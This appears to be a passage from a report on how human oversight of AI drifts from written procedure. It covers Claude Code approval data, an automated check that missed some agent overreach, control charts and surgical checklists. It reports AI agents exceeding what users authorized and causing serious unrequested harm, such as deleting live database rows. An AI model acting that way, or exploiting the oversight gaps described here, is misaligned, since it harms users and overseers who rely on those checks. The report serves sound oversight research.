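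Caseworkers at the benefits agency could click through documents and paste in reasons without reading anything. Their scores would rise, and two scorers would still agree on them. The agency can make this less tempting by keeping individual scores out of pay decisions and not announcing which claims it will sample. It also needs a measure that caseworkers can't produce themselves, such as the share of refusals that an auditor would have decided differently after reading the file afresh. If full adherence rises from 55 to 90 percent while that share stays the same, caseworkers may just have learned how to fill in the form.

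## How practice drifts away from policy

An audit that finds good adherence in March is weak evidence of adherence in September, because the workload may have grown and one caseworker's shortcut may have become standard practice across the office. Drift is a gradual, unapproved departure from the written procedure, whereas adaptation is a deliberate change that keeps the procedure's essential components. The two can look the same in a log, and researchers disagree about how much departure a program can tolerate.

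### How soon teachers stopped following the plan

Fidelity can begin to fall within a week of training. Noell et al. (1997), in *Increasing teacher intervention implementation in general-education settings through consultation and performance feedback*, studied teachers who used a reward program to improve the schoolwork of three elementary pupils. The researchers used the program's paperwork to check what the teachers had done. The teachers followed the program adequately for two to four days before their implementation began to deteriorate. It improved markedly when a consultant gave them daily feedback on it. An evaluator who had checked only the second day would have reported a success, so an agency that scores 30 claims in the first week of a new procedure needs to do so again later.

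Researchers call this kind of help performance feedback: someone shows staff data on their own delivery. In *Increasing intervention implementation in general education following consultation*, Noell, Witt and colleagues (2000) studied five teachers who were running a peer tutoring program in reading comprehension. They compared performance feedback with another kind of follow-up, a brief meeting in which a consultant and a teacher discussed how the program was going. The researchers introduced the follow-up at different times for different teachers, which is called a multiple baseline design. If each teacher improves only once their own follow-up begins, a school-wide event is an unlikely cause. Feedback raised implementation more reliably than discussion did.

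Daily visits take a lot of time, so later researchers tried giving feedback less often. In 1998, Mortenson and Witt reported gains from weekly feedback. In a 2005 experiment by Codding and others, which Behaviorist Book Club summarizes, five special education teachers received feedback every other week. At least four improved, and the gains lasted. The same year, Noell and others published a larger test, in which they randomly assigned 45 teachers to feedback, weekly meetings, or meetings that stressed the teacher's commitment to the plan. The feedback group carried out its plans best.

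*The effect of performance feedback on teachers' treatment integrity* (2012), a meta-analysis of small experiments, found that feedback was moderately effective at countering a general tendency for fidelity to decline after training. The effect depended on the skill and the setting.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI reviewers, because comparable experiments with them are hard to find. Oversight may well drift more easily than teaching. A teacher who drops part of a program may notice the pupil getting worse, but a caseworker who stops opening files usually doesn't hear about the wrong refusals that result.

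### Whether departures do harm

In the 1970s the RAND Corporation studied 293 local school projects that the US federal government had funded to spread new teaching practices. These Change Agent studies, led by Paul Berman and Milbrey McLaughlin, found that schools rarely carried out a project as designed. In the successful cases, teachers changed the project to suit their classrooms and also changed how they taught, which McLaughlin called "mutual adaptation". In other cases, teachers changed the project until it matched what they already did. The studies measured success largely by what participants reported, so they are better evidence of how projects changed than of how much pupils benefited.

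Other researchers think departures usually weaken a program. Carroll and colleagues cite the view that supporters have exaggerated the case for local adaptation, at least for programs where the evidence does not support adapting them. A clinic that shortens a proven treatment is delivering an untested one. This argument has less force in AI oversight, where the original procedure is usually untested too. But there is still reason to distrust unplanned changes, because busy people are much more likely to drop a step than to add one. Their changes will tend to reduce checking, whether or not the dropped steps were useful.

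Chambers, Glasgow and Stange took nearly the opposite position in a 2013 paper on how programs last. They rejected the assumption that any departure from the manual reduces a program's benefits, and argued that programs should keep changing as their settings, the people they serve and the evidence change. Their argument suits AI oversight in one respect, since a procedure written for last year's system may miss errors that this year's system makes. But they also wanted organizations to keep measuring results as they made changes. A benefits agency that doesn't know its catch rate can't tell whether a change improved its procedure or removed a step that mattered.

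Carroll and colleagues describe the middle position, which allows flexibility as long as staff keep the essential components. Under this rule, the benefits agency could put the caseworker's view and the score on one screen, provided the score still appears second. It could not let caseworkers read a summary in place of the documents, because that would remove step 1.

It is hard to know which steps are essential. Suppose caseworkers want to skip step 2, recording a view before seeing the score, and the agency lets half of them do so for three months. At 12 planted errors a month, each half would receive 18. If both groups caught about 75 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between them would be about 28 percentage points, so the agency could miss a 20-point fall. It would need to plant more errors, run the test for longer or combine several offices before it could safely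 drop the step. A small trial is still better than letting each caseworker decide privately, because the agency knows who followed which version.

### Policies that were never meant to describe the work

Sociologists think many gaps between policy and practice exist from the start rather than developing through drift. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect them. In their account, following those structures closely could interfere with daily work, so organizations keep the structures separate from the work, which is called decoupling. Organizations also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs.

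A company could adopt human review of its AI system in the same way. The policy would satisfy customers and regulators while staff continued to approve whatever the system recommended. This would happen without an order from any manager if management announced the rule, provided too few reviewers and never asked for the logs.

Comparing the staff time a policy requires with the time budgeted for it can help an investigator distinguish decoupling from drift. If the agency must review 400 claims a month at half an hour each, it needs 200 hours of caseworkers' time. If it budgeted for 20 hours when it adopted the rule, most of the reviews could never have taken place, and there was no earlier period of good practice to drift away from. Managers may have wanted a policy for show, or they may have failed to do the calculation. Their response to the figures is better evidence of their intentions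 than the budget is.

A realistic rule can also become unrealistic as an organization uses more AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. If that output doubled and people read no faster, reading would take the whole week. Employees have responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents' work. A company that required staff to read all AI output would have to change the rule or accept that nobody follows it.

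In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a rule but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but the activity has little to do with the goal. An example would be caseworkers who click through documents and paste in reasons to raise their scores. Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling is becoming more common as outsiders demand more proof that organizations do what they promise. Fidelity scores can expose only policy–practice decoupling.

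### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Some of the best data on how oversight changes with experience come from the use of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

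Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Some other results support this interpretation, since people have less reason to step in if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions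 per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The same figures are also consistent with drift. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published a month later, warns that constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue". A tired user may turn the prompts off because they are annoying rather than because better supervision has replaced them. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work, so it is doubtful that most users who turn off the prompts are monitoring closely. The longest runs also leave more time for something to go wrong unnoticed. One turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from 25 minutes or less three months earlier, although the median was only about 45 seconds.

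The higher interruption rate is only limited evidence of vigilance, because it also depends on the approval settings. A user who has to approve each action can refuse a bad one, whereas a user with auto-approval has to interrupt to stop it. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1 percent of turns in manual sessions and 21 percent in auto-approved sessions, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Raising the share of auto-approved sessions from 20 to 40 percent would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5 to 9 percent without anyone becoming more watchful. A gap this large may be unlikely, but a smaller one would still explain part of the increase.

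Many interruptions also had nothing to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Experienced users may also be a different kind of user from the beginners. The comparison covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first sessions onward to find out whether individuals changed.

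Another result is harder to explain as a better strategy. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but the impracticality of approving each step doesn't mean that complex tasks need less oversight. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, however, and Anthropic's models classified only 0.8 percent of all actions as irreversible. Some customers may also review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

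At a company that requires a person to approve every change, turning off the prompts is a departure from the rule, and the company would need more data to judge it:

| Evidence | Expected with drift | Expected with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | It still requires approval of each action | Someone with authority has changed it and recorded why |
| Where users turn off approval | On any task, including work on live customer data | Mainly on work that they can undo or in isolated test environments |
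| When users intervene | Often after the damage | Usually before a risky action takes effect |
| Catch rate for dangerous actions | Falls as users gain experience | Stays level or rises |

The catch rate is the most informative of these. The company could plant simulated dangerous actions in both manual and auto-approved sessions, then count how many the user refuses or interrupts in time. If experienced users stop as many as beginners do, their lighter supervision is probably good enough for actions of that kind, and the company should change the rule to permit it. If they stop fewer, their interruption rate doesn't justify the lighter supervision.

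Changes over calendar time need the same care. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts in March 2026, compared with 97 percent in August, but the agent and its users had also changed.

### When reviewers lose the skill to disagree

A reviewer can keep following the procedure faithfully and still become worse at finding errors. If an AI system does most of the work, people get less practice doing it themselves and may gradually lose the ability to notice the system's mistakes.

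The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and others published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

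The doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centers were also busier, with total examinations, including those with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382. Hurried or tired doctors might find fewer growths even if their skills hadn't declined. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have gotten used to waiting for the software to point out growths, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

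Deference differs from lost skill, although both leave errors uncorrected. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis work through a data problem with an AI agent. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favor. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and a single session is too short for anyone to lose much skill. When the specialists explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. A caseworker's written reason, even if specific and sensible, could likewise have come from the system the caseworker was reviewing.

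The benefits agency can test for both deference and loss of skill by giving caseworkers a few claims each month with no score and no sign that the system flagged them. If they decide these claims well but follow wrong scores on others, they still have the skill and are deferring to the system. If their unaided decisions get worse over the years, they are probably losing the skill. Step 2 already provides similar data wherever an auditor has established the correct decision. The unscored claims also give caseworkers practice, although nobody knows how many they would need to stay competent.

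### Detecting drift with a control chart

Adherence will vary from month to month even if nothing has changed, so a manager needs a way to decide when a fall is more than chance. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s, when the engineer Walter Shewhart developed them at the Bell telephone company. The chart shows a measurement over time, with a center line at its usual level and limits on either side. For a proportion, the limits are

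p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p̄ is the average proportion in a baseline period and n is the number of cases in each sample.

Suppose the agency has improved its procedure, so that caseworkers now complete every applicable step in 90 percent of claims. The evaluator scores 100 randomly chosen claims a month. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03, so limits set three standard errors from 90 percent are 81 and 99 percent. A month at 86 percent is within the normal range, and a manager who demanded an explanation would probably be asking about random variation. The agency should investigate a month at 80 percent, because if true adherence were still 90 percent, a result below 81 percent would occur in only about one month in 500.

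The limits catch sudden falls in adherence quickly but gradual ones slowly. If adherence dropped to 70 percent, the next month's sample would almost certainly fall below the lower limit. If it slipped to 85 percent and stayed there, each month's sample would have only about an 11 percent chance of falling below the limit, and the agency would wait nine months on average for a signal. Drift is usually gradual, so the evaluator should also look for runs of months on the same side of the center line. A common rule treats eight in a row as a signal.

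Here is a possible year at the agency:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adherence (%) | 91 | 89 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 88 | 86 | 87 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 80 |

Month 12 is the first to fall below the limit. But month 9 is the eighth in a row below 90 percent, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand such runs. The agency therefore gets its warning three months earlier under the second rule.

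The center line has to stay at the baseline level. If the evaluator recalculated it every month from the latest results, a slow decline would lower the limits too and might never cause a signal. The evaluator should also take a similar number of claims from each caseworker every month, so that changes in who handled the sample don't look like changes in practice. A result above the upper limit also needs checking. If adherence jumps to 100 percent, caseworkers may have improved, or a software update may have begun opening the documents automatically.

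A control chart can't detect that people have never followed a procedure. An office whose rate of full adherence has always been about 40 percent will produce a steady line well within the limits, because the chart compares the office with its own past. The agency therefore needs a minimum standard for adherence too. It should also plot the catch rate on a separate chart, since caseworkers may keep completing the steps while getting worse at finding errors.

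### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Performance feedback has the strongest evidence, including one study of a task that resembles case review. In *Using performance feedback to enhance implementation fidelity of the problem-solving team process*, Burns, Peters and Noell used a 20-item checklist to give feedback to elementary school teams that meet to decide how to help struggling pupils. The teams, at three schools, followed their procedure more closely afterward. Carroll and colleagues describe an exercise program for women with hip fractures in which the designers watched the trainers at work, told them where they had departed from the program, and achieved high fidelity.

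An agency would have to give the feedback itself, and there is less evidence for that. *Increasing Teacher Treatment Integrity Through Performance Feedback Provided By School Personnel* notes that in most earlier studies, researchers gave the feedback rather than school staff. Staff may respond differently to a supervisor who can affect their careers. It is also unclear how long feedback has to continue. Gross (2013), in *Enhancing treatment integrity through systematic fading with indiscriminable contingencies*, points out that researchers have studied how to raise fidelity more than how to maintain it. The agency could start with weekly feedback, reduce it gradually, and use the control chart to see whether adherence holds.

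The feedback should be specific and private. "You recorded your view before seeing the score in 14 of 20 claims, and the other six all included medical evidence" shows a caseworker what to change and may reveal a problem with medical claims. The feedback should draw on observation or repeated reviews as well as the log.

Simple, specific programs tend to be followed more closely, but most of the evidence compares different programs, so it only indirectly supports simplifying one that staff have stopped following. Still, if caseworkers skip a step because a document takes two minutes to load, fixing the software is likely to help more than reminding them.

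Training works well at first, especially when it includes practice. *Findings Across Practitioner Training Studies in Special Education* (2017) found improvement in 521 of 626 possible comparisons. The most consistent gains came from behavioral skills training, which combines instruction, demonstration, practice and feedback. Written instructions, demonstrations and spoken feedback were each associated with higher fidelity. These results do not show that repeating a course will stop drift, because the decline in the classroom studies began after teachers had learned what to do. Refresher training makes most sense when staff have forgotten a step, the procedure has changed, or unaided decisions show that skills have declined.

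Organizations often try several remedies at once. Merle, Cook and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis of implementation strategy effectiveness on general education teacher adherence*, explain that schools' support strategies often come as a package, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. An agency with several offices could test feedback by introducing it in one office each month, as in the classroom experiments, and checking whether adherence rises in each office only after feedback starts there.

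Sometimes the right response is to rewrite the rule. Anthropic has in effect done this for Claude Code. According to *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode instead of asking for manual approval. This is an adaptation only if the automated check does the job of manual approval. In Anthropic's March tests, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who had carefully reviewed every action. It also said that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

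A company that adopts such a default should therefore decide and record in writing which of its systems still need human approval. Some legal requirements for human review prohibit such a change entirely.

Rewriting a rule to match what people already do also raises measured adherence immediately, even though nobody works differently. If the benefits agency dropped step 2, caseworkers who had been skipping it would count as fully adherent. The evaluator should mark the date of the change on the control chart and calculate a new baseline for adherence, but keep the old baseline for the catch rate, which should not fall just because the rule has changed.

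## Whether following the procedure makes oversight better

Measuring fidelity is worth the effort mainly if a procedure works better when people follow it more closely. Evaluators have tested this in schools, psychotherapy and surgery, with mixed results.

Comparing a procedure's fidelity score with its results, such as the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, gives four possible situations:

| | Good results | Bad results |
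|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | Keep the procedure, but don't credit it with the results until a comparison shows that it made a difference. | Suspect the design. More training in the same steps is unlikely to help. |
| Low fidelity | Find out what reviewers do instead, since the written procedure can't be the main reason for the results. | Don't judge the design yet. Find out why people didn't follow it. |

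Managers make Type III errors in the bottom right cell. They can also easily misread the top left cell if they judge results by how few wrong decisions go out, because an accurate AI system would produce few even if nobody checked its work.

### Prevention programs

The main evidence that following a procedure as written helps comes from programs for children and adolescents. In *Implementation Matters*, Durlak and DuPre (2008) reviewed studies of 542 such programs, on subjects including drug use, bullying and health. Most of the studies came from five meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies.

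In a meta-analysis of 59 mentoring studies, programs that monitored their own delivery had an average effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring. An effect size is the difference between participants and a comparison group, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. At 0.18, the average participant does better than about 57 percent of the comparison group, and at 0.06, better than about 52 percent. In another meta-analysis, of 143 drug prevention programs, well-delivered programs had effect sizes 0.34 higher than poorly delivered ones.

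Durlak and DuPre also report that better delivery could make programs up to 12 times as effective. That figure is a projection from 46 drug prevention programs with an average effect of only 0.02. Researchers used a regression to estimate that the effect would have been 0.24 if staff had delivered the programs consistently and intensively, and if the comparison groups had received no other drug prevention services. The ratio is large partly because 0.02 is close to zero, and part of the increase comes from the change to the comparison groups, which is unrelated to fidelity.

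A further 59 studies measured delivery more directly. In 45 of them, better delivery was associated with better results on at least half of the outcomes. Two studies measured delivery using both teachers' own reports and observers' scores. The teachers' reports were unrelated to any of the three outcomes, while the observers' scores were related to all three in one study and two in the other.

Durlak and DuPre found that programs often had good results with delivery levels around 60 percent. Few programs reached more than 80 percent, and none achieved perfect delivery. But an agency shouldn't adopt 60 percent as its target for AI oversight, because a pupil who misses some lessons still benefits from the others, while a claimant whose file nobody opens isn't protected by the careful review of someone else's claim.

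### Therapists who follow the manual

Psychotherapy researchers have found much weaker links. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, combined 36 studies that rated how closely therapists followed a treatment manual and how skillfully they did so. The correlation with patients' improvement was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was statistically significant. Differences in adherence therefore accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in improvement.

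*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies, all of which used trained raters and recorded or transcribed sessions. Adherence still had no significant correlation with outcomes (0.06), while competence had a small one (0.17). A few studies rated a combination of the two, usually called integrity, and found correlations of 0.15 to 0.23, but from only seven samples.

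These results don't show that therapists could ignore the manual without harm. Many of the studies took place within clinical trials, where supervisors train and monitor therapists, so nearly all the therapists follow the manual fairly closely. When adherence varies little, its correlation with anything else shrinks. If the correlation among all therapists were 0.30 and adherence in a trial varied only a third as much, the correlation in the trial would be about 0.10. For this reason, Power and colleagues think the link may be stronger in ordinary clinics.

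### Why faithful sites may do better anyway

A link between fidelity and results doesn't prove that fidelity caused the results. A school with a capable principal and experienced teachers will probably deliver a program faithfully, and its pupils might do well without the program. The competence result in psychotherapy may be an example of this problem, which statisticians call confounding. The correlation of 0.17 comes from studies that didn't account for some therapists getting better results than others overall. In seven samples that did, the correlation was 0.03 and not significant.

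Difficult cases can have the same effect, as a Dutch hospital's use of the surgical safety checklist shows. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the hospital's staff fully completed the checklist in 39 percent of operations. The odds of death were 77 percent lower than before the checklist was introduced when staff completed it, and 57 percent higher when they didn't use it at all.

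The second figure reveals the problem, because patients whose teams skipped the checklist received roughly the same care as patients had before it existed. Skipping it is therefore unlikely to have raised their risk by half, and they were probably sicker to begin with. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues note in a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), that hospitals tend to omit the checklist for high-risk patients, such as those who need emergency surgery. Caseworkers may likewise complete all five steps on simple claims and skip some on complicated ones, where the AI system makes more mistakes.

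### Randomization and complier analysis

Random assignment deals with much of this problem. Suppose the benefits agency randomly assigns 4,000 flagged claims either to the five-step procedure or to its old routine. Caseworkers follow the procedure in half of the claims assigned to it. An auditor then rechecks every claim to find the wrong refusals:

| | New procedure | Old routine |
|---|---|---|
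| Claims where caseworkers follow the procedure, or would have | 10 wrong of 1,000 | 30 wrong of 1,000 |
| Other claims | 50 wrong of 1,000 | 50 wrong of 1,000 |
| All claims | 60 wrong of 2,000 (3%) | 80 wrong of 2,000 (4%) |

Caseworkers chose to follow the new procedure on easier claims. That choice helps explain why an evaluator who looked only at the new procedure would see errors in 1 percent of the claims where they followed it and 5 percent of the others.

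The difference between all claims assigned to the procedure and all claims assigned to the old routine is 1 point, known as the intention-to-treat effect. It is a fair estimate of what the agency gained by introducing the procedure, including the claims where caseworkers ignored it.

Complier analysis estimates how much the procedure helped where caseworkers followed it. Nobody can observe which claims under the old routine would have received the full procedure, so the first two figures in the right-hand column have to be inferred. If the procedure made no difference where caseworkers didn't follow it, those claims would have had 50 errors under either arrangement. That leaves 30 errors under the old routine to compare with 10 under the new one, a difference of 2 points. The general formula is

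effect where followed = intention-to-treat effect / share of cases where people followed the procedure

or 1 / 0.5 = 2 points. Half of the apparent 4-point benefit came from the choice of claims.

The calculation assumes that the procedure did nothing for the other claims. A caseworker who opened the file but forgot to record a view might still have caught an error, in which case 2 points is too high. The assumption works best for something like a vaccine, which a person either receives or doesn't. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers don't carry habits from one arrangement to the other. Assigning whole offices to one arrangement or the other would reduce that risk, but the agency would need more claims.

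Even 4,000 claims might not be enough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1-point difference runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Planted errors would give the agency more information per claim, because each one tests whether the reviewer can stop a mistake.

An organization can also randomize a single step or the support reviewers receive, such as feedback. If feedback raises adherence in randomly chosen offices but their catch rate stays the same, the extra adherence probably achieved little. The heart-sound trial randomized one step and found no benefit from having physicians record a view first.

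### A school trial analyzed 27 ways

The result of a complier analysis can depend on how researchers define "following the program". O'Brien, Santos and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CACE closed*, using a trial of Passport, an 18-lesson course that teaches children to cope with difficulties such as bullying. The trial randomly assigned 62 English primary schools, with 2,425 pupils, to Passport or their usual teaching. Overall, Passport had no significant effect on bullying, loneliness or support from friends.

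The researchers then asked whether Passport had helped pupils whose teachers delivered it well. They defined good delivery in nine ways, using lessons delivered, fidelity, quality, pupils' engagement and attendance, mostly with both a moderate and a high threshold. For each definition, they used a statistical model to estimate which control pupils would have received good delivery if their school had been offered Passport. They analysed three outcomes for each definition, making 27 analyses.

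Twenty-six of the 27 tests showed no significant effect. In the other, pupils in classes with high attendance reported less support from friends than comparable control pupils. With 27 tests at the usual threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if Passport had no effect, so this result doesn't show that the course did harm. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that poor delivery doesn't explain Passport's failure. They think a more likely reason is that about 60 percent of teachers were already using similar programs.

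The data on delivery are a weak point. Teachers rated their own delivery once, at the end of the course, and the average scores ranged from 82 to 93 percent. Some reported high fidelity while also describing activities they had changed or left out. If the ratings did not distinguish faithful teachers from unfaithful ones, no choice of threshold could do so. The trial does suggest that an oversight procedure could have no effect because caseworkers were already doing much the same checks before anyone wrote them down.

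### The Ontario checklist dispute

The best-known argument about whether a procedure failed or people failed to follow it concerns surgical checklists in Ontario. In the WHO's 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after the hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

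Urbach and colleagues compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterward, leaving a gap on either side of the change. The data covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 percent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 percent after that.

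The patient safety expert Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). He pointed out that whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, made the same point in *When checklists work and when they don't*, comparing the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. British hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption, but observers there saw staff follow the critical elements in only 9 percent of cases. Gawande also thought the Ontario study was too small and too early to detect a real benefit. In US veterans' hospitals that trained their teams for a day, deaths took three months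 to begin falling but eventually fell by 18 percent.

Urbach and colleagues answered that hardly anyone had considered that the checklist might not work. Earlier studies had mostly compared hospitals before and after they adopted it, without randomization, a method that often exaggerates benefits. The promised halving of surgical deaths was also implausibly large, because it would require more of those deaths to be preventable than earlier research suggested, and because many of the checklist's items were already standard practice in North America.

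In the Ontario results, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. Requiring hospitals to adopt and report on a checklist therefore almost certainly didn't halve deaths there, unless something else was raising them at the same time. But the interval includes an 18 percent reduction, like the one in the veterans' hospitals.

The figures can't show how well the checklist works when teams use it properly. An earlier meta-analysis found a 43 percent reduction in deaths. If that was correct and Ontario's teams properly used the checklist in only a fifth of operations, deaths would have fallen by about 9 percent (0.43 × 0.2), which is close to what happened. The result would be the same if teams always used the checklist properly and it prevented only 9 percent of deaths. The fall could also have happened by chance, even if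 the checklist had no effect.

The critics are probably right that the reported compliance figures were too high, given what observers have found elsewhere. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, a study of a large Canadian teaching hospital, found that the hospital's official compliance figures came from a separate form, not the checklist. But even if teams used the checklist less than they reported, more use might not have saved lives. Nobody observed a random sample of Ontario operations at the time, so neither side could settle the question. If supporters blame every bad result on poor use without measuring how teams used the checklist, no result could show that the checklist doesn't work.

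Later trials haven't fully settled the question either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two randomized trials. In one, with 700 patients in India, deaths fell significantly. In the other, at two Norwegian hospitals, complications fell, but the researchers excluded the 25.6 percent of checklist-group operations in which teams didn't follow the checklist. Those patients may have been harder to treat, so excluding them could have reintroduced the bias that randomization is meant to prevent.

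### Green's case against human oversight policies

In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some stress that officials may override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all three approaches assume people can oversee these algorithms effectively, which research suggests they can't. People often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and explanations of how an algorithm works haven't reliably helped.

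Green also argued that these policies do harm. They make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that sold it. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

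If Green is right, many oversight procedures belong in the top right cell of the table, and raising fidelity would mostly improve the records of ineffective reviews.

Other researchers accept much of this evidence but think oversight can work under the right conditions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight. The easiest is taking over when the AI system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. The next is detecting its errors. The hardest is for the person and the system to do better together than either could alone, which requires the person to correct the system's mistakes without changing its good outputs. Detecting errors depends on whether the errors are visible and whether the reviewer can spot them and respond effectively.

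Whether a reviewer's rejection stops an action depends partly on engineering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but lets the software proceed, from a gate, which prevents the rejected action.

Trained airport screeners catch most of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images, so the evidence doesn't support a blanket claim that people can't detect rare errors. But screeners mainly search images rather than check a machine's conclusions, and few people assigned to oversee AI systems get as much practice and feedback.

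Oversight may still fail once the listed conditions are in place. Its defenders could repeat the mistake of the checklist's supporters by blaming every failure on a missing condition. An agency can avoid this by naming the conditions in advance, providing them, and then measuring the catch rate. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable on either view. For example, a benefits agency could run its AI system for a few months on old claims that include known errors before the system affects anyone's payments.

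### Harm in flagged coding sessions

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems seems to offer direct evidence about human approval in ordinary use. Among these sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if an AI grader rated it at least 7 out of 10, which would include deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm was more common with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

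The main difficulty is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto mode lets the agent do more in each session, giving it more chances to trigger a flag over something minor. Flagging could instead have biased the comparison against auto mode. Readers can't tell which way the comparison is biased, if at all, without the number of sessions of each kind.

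Users also chose their own mode. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have done more of their most dangerous work with manual approval, and a mistake in such work is more likely to score 7 or above. The comparison also excluded users who had not agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, and companies with sensitive systems may be especially likely to refuse.

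Even a fair comparison of the two modes would only measure the effect of asking people for approval, however they respond, much like an intention-to-treat effect. It wouldn't show whether careful approval prevents harm. To test that, Anthropic could randomly give some users fewer prompts with better information, check whether they read the prompts more closely, and count serious harm across all sessions.

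### Other purposes of review

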